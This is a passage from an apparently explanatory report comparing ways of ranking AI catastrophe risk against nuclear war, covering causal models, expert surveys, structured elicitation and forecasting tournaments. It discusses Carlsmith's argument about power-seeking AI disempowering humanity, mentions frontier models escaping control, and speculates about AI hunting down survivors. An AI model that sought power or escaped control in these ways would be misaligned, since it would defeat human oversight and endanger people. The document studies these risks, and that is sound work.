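The National Academies also concluded that relative risks may be more useful to a decision-maker than absolute ones. The committee was thinking of comparisons between policy options or between types of nuclear attack, where the things compared share many unknowns. Its conclusion doesn't directly support ranking AI against nuclear war, because the two have few unknowns in common.

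For the 2024 report, the committee reviewed US government practice and found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception is an assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail, produced by Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Analysts update it daily, and officials briefed the president on it at least twice early in the crisis over Ukraine. However, it is qualitative, and the National Academies found that its official scope excludes accidental and inadvertent launches, as well as new technologies such as AI.

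The committee concluded that the government lacked the capability to analyse how a failure of deterrence across military, economic and other domains could lead to nuclear use. The National Academies argued that building this capability would support better-informed decisions. This is compatible with the 2023 report's doubts about an overall figure, because drawing the tree can reveal a neglected route to war even if that figure is too uncertain to use.

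### Famine and the dispute over soot

Estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill also depend on a chain of steps. The Pentagon's models deal mainly with blast and other immediate effects of military interest. Famine models cover nuclear winter, from burning cities to failed harvests.

*Extinction of the human species* reports an estimate by Xia and colleagues that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. According to Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict*, fires in the larger war would put up to 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and cut global calorie production by up to 90 per cent. Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects.

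Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. Both groups largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) explains that they disagree about whether burning cities would send it that high. Height matters because soot in the lower atmosphere falls or washes out within days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Ross attributes the laboratories' doubts partly to their interest in a strong nuclear posture. That interest is a reason to want independent checks, but it does not settle how high the smoke would rise.

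The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the whole causal chain, from the choice of targets to the response of food markets. The review committee ran no models of its own, and fallout was outside its scope. It found that uncertainty accumulates with every step. Researchers know little about how much of a modern city would burn, or how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. Some earlier studies assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, while the committee thought about half was more likely. It proposed four scenarios for future work, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads.

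This dispute affects the likelihood of a nuclear catastrophe as well as its severity. If the threshold for catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, a war between India and Pakistan would easily pass it by Xia and colleagues' estimates, and an analyst would have to include the chance of that war in the total probability of nuclear catastrophe. If little soot reaches the stratosphere, the same war may fall short of the threshold, and the analyst would leave it out. Barrett and colleagues' model can't be used to estimate the chance of that war because it covers only the United States and Russia.

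### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known causal argument about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. The argument concerns loss of control, not misuse. It applies to systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking. Carlsmith split the argument into a series of premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

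| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, such as $1 trillion or more | 65% |
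| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent in 2022. All of these numbers are judgements rather than counts of events. They are now mostly of historical interest, but the argument's structure still helps to show where people disagree. Someone who thinks that developers have already built such systems, or certainly will, can set the first premise to 100 per cent, which raises the original product from 5 to 8 per cent. Granting the second premise as well raises it to 10 per cent. The rest of the argument is about whether developers can make such systems safe and whether people could stop a failure from spreading. Incidents like the one at AISI in July 2026 are some evidence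 on both questions, but that incident caused no known harm, whereas the argument concerns harm on the scale of a trillion dollars.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Later researchers have tried to turn this kind of argument into a standard procedure. In 2017, Barrett and Baum, who had helped build the inadvertent-war model, drew fault trees for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. Touzet and colleagues note that Barrett and Baum did not quantify these trees.

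*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the methods used for reactors fit AI badly. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, measure how often each one fails, and combine the rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts this way. Unlike a breaker, an AI system can also find routes to failure that its designers never considered.

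Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, rather than use component failure rates. The assessors trace routes forwards to possible harms and backwards from them, and record every assumption. They place each scenario in a broad band of likelihood and one of six bands of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood by multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm.

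Bands avoid false precision, but they limit what a ranking can show. If an assessor knows each of those three factors only to within a factor of ten, the product can vary by a factor of a thousand, so two hazards would have to be very far apart for their order to be clear.

For misuse, analysts can start from attacks that already happen. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that Murray and colleagues developed in 2025 for estimating how often people attempt a given attack, how likely they are to complete each step and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how much an AI system with a given test score would change each figure. Researchers have applied the method to cyberattacks, where at least some of the starting figures come from records. Those records may become less useful as attackers adopt AI, because there will be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

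Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, list how to handle links between steps as one of the open problems for AI risk models. Five inputs have ten possible pairwise correlations, and ten inputs have 45. Most current models treat all of these as zero, which Jackson and colleagues say analysts can rarely justify. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection, so both steps become easier together. As in the false alarm example, ignoring such a link makes the estimate too low. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers also use what they learn from a hundred failed phishing attempts in the next one, so treating attempts as independent understates the chance that one eventually succeeds.

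Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how each probability depends on others, can represent causal links. But the number of probabilities that experts must supply can grow exponentially, and standard networks cannot represent feedback, such as defenders responding to attackers who then change their tactics. No one can yet check the results against outcomes, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, because there are no records of AI catastrophes.

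### Data, judgement and missing routes

| Part of the chain | Inadvertent US–Russian war | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Counts of false alarms, more than 40 years old | Some records of cyberattacks; for loss of control, mainly tests |
| Whether safeguards hold | A few real cases, and an assumption about the rest | Test results that may not carry over to ordinary use |
| The decisive step | Judgement about what a leader would do | Judgement about what attackers or AI systems would do, and whether people could stop them |
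| How many die | Physics for the blast, disputed models for famine | Mostly judgement |
| Known routes | Incomplete, but all end with the use of a nuclear weapon | Incomplete, and they end in many different ways |

The nuclear model has better data than the AI model, but mostly on its early steps. Even these data may be out of date, because NORAD stopped releasing false alarm rates in the mid-1980s. The time available for a decision and the chance that a leader would launch were among the inputs that contributed most to the spread of the results. Nobody has observed either a leader launching on a false alarm or AI systems disempowering humanity.

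Neither list of routes can be complete. The nuclear list is easier to check because every route must pass through a limited number of weapons and the people who control them, whereas general-purpose AI has no such bottleneck. Jackson and colleagues report that many current models of AI risk may in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. Comparing a fairly full list for nuclear war with a short one for AI would therefore tend to rank AI too low. On the other hand, some of the listed routes to AI catastrophe may turn out to be impossible, while every element of the nuclear routes, from the missiles to the false alarms, already exists.

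An analyst could still compare the two best-known results. Carlsmith originally estimated a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070. Over 49 years, Barrett and colleagues' median implies a 36 per cent chance of inadvertent nuclear war, and their range runs from 1 to 97 per cent. Because a nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, the ranking also depends on the fraction of such wars that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. At the median, nuclear war ranks first only if that fraction is more than about one in seven. At the top of the range, one in nineteen would be enough, and at the bottom AI ranks first even if every such war would destroy those prospects. *Extinction of the human species* judges it unlikely that a nuclear war would cause extinction directly, but neither model estimates the fraction.

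### Do long chains bias the answer downward?

If an outcome requires ten steps, each with a 70 per cent chance, its overall chance is only 3 per cent, even though no single step looks doubtful. Some critics conclude that an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples was a forecast from August 2015, in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about even odds at each stage, and so about a 2 per cent chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

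Splitting a step into smaller ones does not by itself bias the estimate. A step with a 50 per cent chance can become two steps with chances of 80 and 62.5 per cent, and the product is still 50 per cent. The bias comes from how people estimate the probabilities. They may forget that a candidate who has survived five stages of a contest is probably stronger than he looked at the start, or hesitate to put any step at 95 per cent. They may also leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome. The National Academies warn of a related problem, that analysts can add detail to a scenario until its likelihood becomes very small. A low probability for one detailed scenario is only weak evidence that the broader class of events is unlikely.

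Small errors compound quickly if they are all in the same direction. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of Carlsmith's first five premises raises the result from 5 to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 2 per cent.

Errors can also make an estimate too high. Barrett and colleagues thought some of their inputs were probably overestimates, including the chance of nuclear terrorism and the inputs they had given a wide, flat range. They also thought the total might be too low because they had left out some routes, and they advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular outputs. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that contains it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps helps guard against that mistake. Analysts can look for bias in either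 direction by merging steps, or by having a second group estimate the whole event without seeing the chain.

The argument about missing routes is the strongest part of the objection because it does not depend on anyone's psychology. Leaving out a real route can only lower the total, so an AI estimate with missing routes is a lower bound, provided the probabilities of the included steps are not too high. If this bound were above the highest plausible estimate for nuclear war at the same threshold, AI would rank first. A bound below the nuclear estimate would not settle the order, because the missing routes could make up the difference.

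## Surveys and structured elicitation of experts

Causal models of nuclear war and AI catastrophe both depend on judgement at the decisive steps, so many researchers skip the model and ask specialists about the danger as a whole. Specialists can then at least allow for routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed. Whether their answers support a ranking depends on who answered, what exactly they were asked and how the researchers combined the answers.

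### Rankings of concern

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks AI and war among 33 global risks, based on a survey of more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society. Respondents scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Over two years, armed conflict involving states ranked fifth and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked thirtieth. Over ten years, AI ranked fifth and armed conflict was outside the top ten.

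The same people gave both sets of scores, so the time horizon alone reversed the order. Armed conflict may rank lower over ten years only because other risks overtook it, since the next ten years include the next two and conflict can't be less likely over the longer period. Respondents also gave each risk a single score and no probability, so a 6 for AI could come from someone who expects moderate harm with near certainty or from someone who fears a small chance of disaster. The score for armed conflict doesn't measure concern about nuclear war, since most armed conflicts involve no nuclear weapons. The Forum lists nuclear weapons in a separate entry with biological and chemical weapons.

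People who work on national security probably know more about nuclear weapons than most of the Forum's respondents do. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports a survey of 111 of them conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They included current and former officials, military officers and academic or technical experts. Misuse of AI by adversaries was the most commonly chosen threat to US national security, with 72 per cent putting it in their top three, and automated disinformation came second. Both are dangers from AI, so the answers don't rank AI against nuclear weapons. The sample also leaned towards people already engaged with the subject, since 93 per cent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, supported the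 survey.

The Institute for Security and Technology also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050, and 40 per cent of respondents put the chance at 5 per cent or more. It asked separately how much risk they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 per cent put the actual risk at or above that level, so apparently some people who gave a chance below 5 per cent still found it too high.

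News also changes what people worry about. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said the recent incidents in which frontier models escaped control all happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results.

Surveys of AI researchers can give almost opposite impressions depending on whether they ask about worry or probability. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3 per cent gave priority to existential risks. But in a different survey from 2023, half the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent or more. Both results can be right, because a researcher may give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential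 threat of AI?*, the London team explains that its answers are useful for showing how people close to the technology perceive its risks, not as forecasts.

The Doomsday Clock is also an expert judgement. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set it at 85 seconds to midnight, after a board of experts discussed nuclear weapons, climate change, biological dangers and AI together. The Clock has one setting for all of these threats and no probability for any of them, so it can't be used to rank them.

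### Asking for a probability

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published papers at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

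The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. With a gap this large, the choice between the two can decide a ranking. Suppose five specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 62 per cent, and five others put the chance of an equally bad nuclear war at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 per cent. Nuclear war ranks first by median (8 against 5), but AI ranks first by mean (16 against 8). The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean suits a decision-maker who thinks that each specialist is equally likely to be right and who can't safely ignore the one who said 62.

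The wording of the question matters about as much. AI Impacts asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment resulting from "human inability to control" advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question about AI advances, even though the broader question covers every such catastrophe. The added detail probably made the event seem likelier, as in Tversky and Kahneman's study. The answers about automation were even less consistent. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not expect an even chance of every occupation being fully automatable until 2116, although occupations consist of tasks.

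Even the answer format can push estimates up. When Kestin and Soares adapted the extinction question for an audience at Harvard, they offered seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%", and counted everyone who chose it as 2.5% when calculating averages. A person who thought the chance was one in a million therefore counted as one in forty in the average. Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. This settles one of the five choices that a comparison needs, but it makes the answers hard to compare with those from 2023.

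AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse. If other sceptics reacted the same way, the published figures are too high for the profession as a whole, by an unknown amount.

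A newer survey suggests growing unease. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers could hold this policy preference because they think catastrophe is likely, or because they think even a small chance of it is too much to accept for the benefits.

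### The same people on several hazards

A survey must cover both AI and nuclear war to rank one against the other. In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks how likely each of several hazards was to kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The median estimates for six of the hazards were as follows:

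| Hazard | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

These respondents thought nuclear war was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but only a fifth as likely to kill everyone. Each row is a rough exceedance curve, and the curves for nuclear war and AI cross somewhere between a billion deaths and extinction. This rank reversal comes from real people's answers to the same questionnaire, over the same time horizon.

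The survey is still weak evidence about the size of either risk. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They excluded blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to take such catastrophes seriously. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out that the AI question covered only extinction from "superintelligent AI" by 2100, so it left out disasters that humanity survives and any caused by less capable systems. An epidemic that terrorists designed with today's AI would have belonged under engineered pandemics.

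The philosopher Toby Ord published another widely cited comparison in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, in the next hundred years. His estimates were 1 in 10 for unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human interests), 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His estimate for AI is therefore about a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, while in the 2008 survey the estimated risk of extinction was five times as high for AI as for nuclear war.

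Ord presents these figures as personal judgements and says that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the AI and nuclear figures were both off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 11 or as high as 900. AI would rank first in either case, so the ranking holds within Ord's margin of error even though the ratio varies widely. But readers who disagree with Ord about how hard AI is to control have no reason to stay within that margin. The table also doesn't independently confirm the 2008 survey, because Ord worked at the institute that ran it. Ord's table and the survey's extinction column both concern the most severe threshold, where AI ranks highest in such comparisons, and neither implies that AI is more likely than nuclear war to kill a hundred million people.

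### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Structured elicitation aims to remove avoidable errors from expert judgement, such as those caused by misread questions or deference to senior colleagues. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed one such method, Delphi, in the 1950s. A coordinator sends the same questionnaire to each expert, who answers privately. The coordinator then circulates the group's figures and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. The process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

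In one of RAND's first exercises, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the later answers were more accurate. People who revise towards the middle of a group may be learning from better arguments or giving way to the majority.

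In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert studies the question alone, then gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate. Considering the extremes first makes experts less likely to settle on one figure and draw a narrow range around it. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names and leads a discussion of why they differ. In a comparison of AI with nuclear war, the discussion might reveal that one expert had been thinking of extinction and another of a million deaths. The experts then make a second private estimate. The facilitator averages these estimates, since the protocol doesn't aim for agreement.

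Both procedures usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed weighting experts by their performance instead, using a method called the classical model. Each expert answers the real questions as well as test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst already knows. For each quantity, the expert gives three values, and the truth should fall below them 5, 50 and 95 per cent of the time. These values define four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers.

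The analyst compares these expected shares, *p*, with the actual shares, *s*, by adding up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals. The sum is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The analyst then multiplies the sum by twice the number of test questions and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the calibration score, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Three invented experts who answer 20 test questions show how sharply the score falls as calibration worsens.

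| Expert | True answers in each of the four intervals | True answers outside the expert's 5–95% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.0001 |

An expert who always gives enormous ranges could be well calibrated but useless. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If expert B's information score is 1.6 times expert A's, the two carry about the same weight. Expert C's ranges miss half the answers, and no realistic gain in precision would make up for that. The analyst can also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off. The final estimate is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

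The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one. A volcanologist can answer questions about past eruptions before estimating the chance of the next. An AI specialist could answer questions about last year's cyberattacks or the test results of new models, but doing well on these wouldn't show that they can judge the chance of losing control of a future system. Similarly, questions about past false alarms wouldn't show who can predict what a president would do. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from specialists as an obstacle to modelling AI risk. Even so, asking AI and nuclear specialists the same general test questions could show whether one group is more overconfident, which matters for any ranking that combines their estimates.

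### A Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) used the Delphi method to compare 24 categories of AI risk. Of the 272 specialists recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each category in their own field, the specialists distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), to show how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. In the second and third rounds, they could revise their answers after seeing the panel's earlier answers and reasons.

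Five categories had the highest average severity under business as usual. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Category | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
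| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The averages differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale, so the order within the top five means very little. The order also depends on the measure. Competition shares first place on average severity but ranks fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe, and it falls further when precautions are taken into account. The panel's ranking of concerns also differed from its ranking of risks. When each member chose three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks led with 27 per cent, and overreliance on AI came eighth despite ranking only twentieth by severity.

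The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 categories. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates, which would imply at least an 85 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes in five years if the dangers were separate and independent. They did not ask the panel for a combined probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

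"Catastrophic" also has a broad meaning here. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an equally grave harm to something intangible, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005, would meet the financial threshold. The researchers set that threshold at $10 billion in a pilot, then raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that in a year. They acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that small changes to the definitions could move some categories across the 10 per cent line.

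Nuclear war can't be added to this ranking, because the panel didn't rate it and the scale doesn't distinguish between harms above the catastrophic threshold. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would score 5, and so would an AI failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. Comparing 24 AI risks with one another doesn't require many distinctions between the most severe harms, but comparing them with nuclear war does. The specialists also disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, where a comparison with nuclear war would most need reliable estimates.

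### Specialists who choose their own subject

Saeri and colleagues note that their panel members have no track record of accurate forecasting. Some nominated themselves through a public form, and all rated severity only within their own fields, where they may be unusually worried. Comparing surveys of specialists has a more basic problem, because AI specialists usually judge AI and nuclear specialists judge nuclear war, and both groups chose their subject partly because of what they already believed about it.

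Comparing surveys of specialists can make one risk look greater than another simply because worried people are more likely to specialise in it. Suppose half of all computer scientists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and half put it at 10 per cent, an average of 5.5 per cent. If the more worried half are four times as likely to specialise in AI risk, a survey of those specialists will average 8.2 per cent. Suppose political scientists are split the same way on nuclear war, but both halves are equally likely to specialise in it. A survey of nuclear specialists will then average 5.5 per cent, so AI will rank first even though the averages for the two professions as a whole are equal.

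*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of people at a 2026 summit on existential security. According to a comment on it, people who doubt that AI threatens humanity have little reason to become leaders in AI safety, and those who worry mainly about its present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and stay away from such a summit. Kestin and Soares suggest that people who choose a career in AI research, by contrast, may be biased towards low estimates of its dangers. An officer who thought nuclear deterrence was bound to fail might likewise avoid a career in it, while someone else with the same fear might join a disarmament group. A survey of "nuclear specialists" could therefore produce a high or low estimate of risk, depending on which of these people it reaches.

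Specialists may worry because they have studied the subject more closely, so selection doesn't prove them wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21 per cent of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as power. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may look for them.

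The Harvard event gives some evidence on this. Kestin and Soares questioned 89 people before and after it. Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a talk, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Exposure to the arguments can therefore raise newcomers' estimates, but the new estimates aren't necessarily better, particularly as people had just spent an hour with an advocate of one view. Self-selection had a larger effect than the talk. The audience's median was already about 50 per cent beforehand, ten times the median in the 2023 survey, although the extra assumption about unimpeded companies may explain part of the gap. Before the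 talk, 93 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

In 2005 the office of the American senator Richard Lugar asked 85 specialists in national security and non-proliferation to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world. Their average estimates were 16 per cent within five years and 29 per cent within ten. No attack happened, but that is only weak evidence against the estimates, because even if the ten-year figure was right, there was about a seven in ten chance of no attack.

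Comparing Lugar's 16 per cent with the Delphi panel's 21 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, also over five years, would not show that AI is now riskier than nuclear weapons were in 2005. A single nuclear explosion might kill far fewer than a million people, while the Delphi figure includes purely financial damage. The Delphi category also covers the use of AI to develop nuclear weapons, so it would include some nuclear attacks. No one in either group judged both hazards.

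A better design would ask both AI specialists and nuclear specialists about both hazards, using the same thresholds and time horizon, and report each group's answers separately. If both groups ranked the hazards the same way, self-selection would be a less likely explanation for the ranking. If each group ranked its own hazard first, the ranking would depend on which group a government consulted. Every respondent would judge at least one hazard outside their specialty, which is one reason to use generalists in contests that score accuracy, or to have outside experts challenge a government's own assessments.

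## Forecasting tournaments with superforecasters

Specialists can know a great deal about a hazard without being good at forecasting it. Forecasting tournaments test that skill by asking participants to put probabilities on future events and scoring them once the outcomes are known. In tournaments funded by the US government, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues identified generalists who did better than experts and intelligence analysts. These superforecasters showed their skill on questions about elections, protests or the price of gold, usually over a year or two.

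In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. All but one of the superforecasters judged the risks of both AI and nuclear war, using the same thresholds and dates. Their answers can therefore be used to rank the two risks, which is not possible with separate surveys of AI specialists and nuclear specialists.

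### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the organisers, describes the tournament in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier forecasts of harm from AI had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

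The tournament ran online from June to October 2022, in four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw what the other teams had concluded and could revise again. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, and explained their reasoning in writing.

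Participants could earn money for persuading others, since teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments. The organisers also set aside bonuses for accuracy on questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by stating what they believe. In the best-known such rule, the Brier score, the penalty for stating a probability *q* is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 30 per cent expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 30 per cent and 0.25 for stating either 10 or 50 per cent.

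### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check in time

A bonus payable in 2100 would motivate few forecasters, and nobody would be alive to collect one for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy is so slow. For the long-run questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say.

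Each participant gave a personal forecast, then guessed what the superforecasters and the relevant experts would answer. If the superforecasters' median was 0.4 per cent and the experts' was 3 per cent, someone who had guessed 0.5 and 4 would score better than someone who had guessed 5 and 20, whatever either believed about the risk. The hope is that people can guess the conclusions of careful forecasters only by working through the evidence carefully themselves. The choice of group matters, because someone predicting how random passers-by would answer a hard question may do best by saying 50 per cent.

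Karger and colleagues had tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public. They offered 500 people no reward for accuracy, paid another 500 according to the true outcomes, and paid the rest for matching superforecasters' predictions. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. But the answers soon became known, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts for 2100.

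The tournament's published medians are mainly the participants' personal forecasts, which earned no direct reward on the long-run questions. Reciprocal scores still give some indication of whom to believe, and people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median 3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12 per cent for all AI experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, points out that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters well, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters often discuss forecasts with one another, so their scores may reflect familiarity with their colleagues more than insight into AI.

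### The order changes with the threshold

The table gives the final medians, which a Lancet Commission has since used in its own comparison of hazards. "Domain experts" means AI specialists for the AI questions and nuclear specialists for the nuclear ones.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
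| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The ranking reversed in the same way in the 2008 survey at Oxford. The domain experts thought AI was the more likely cause at both thresholds.

The superforecasters' two rankings are consistent. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe suggests they expected roughly 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes and 1 in 6 AI catastrophes to end in extinction. Forecasters argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and spare people in remote places such as Pacific islands. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests a possible reason for the higher AI figure, which is that an AI system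 might deliberately hunt down survivors.

The ranking depends as much on the time horizon as on the threshold. The next table shows each group's median forecast for AI divided by its median for nuclear weapons, so a figure above 1 means AI ranks higher.

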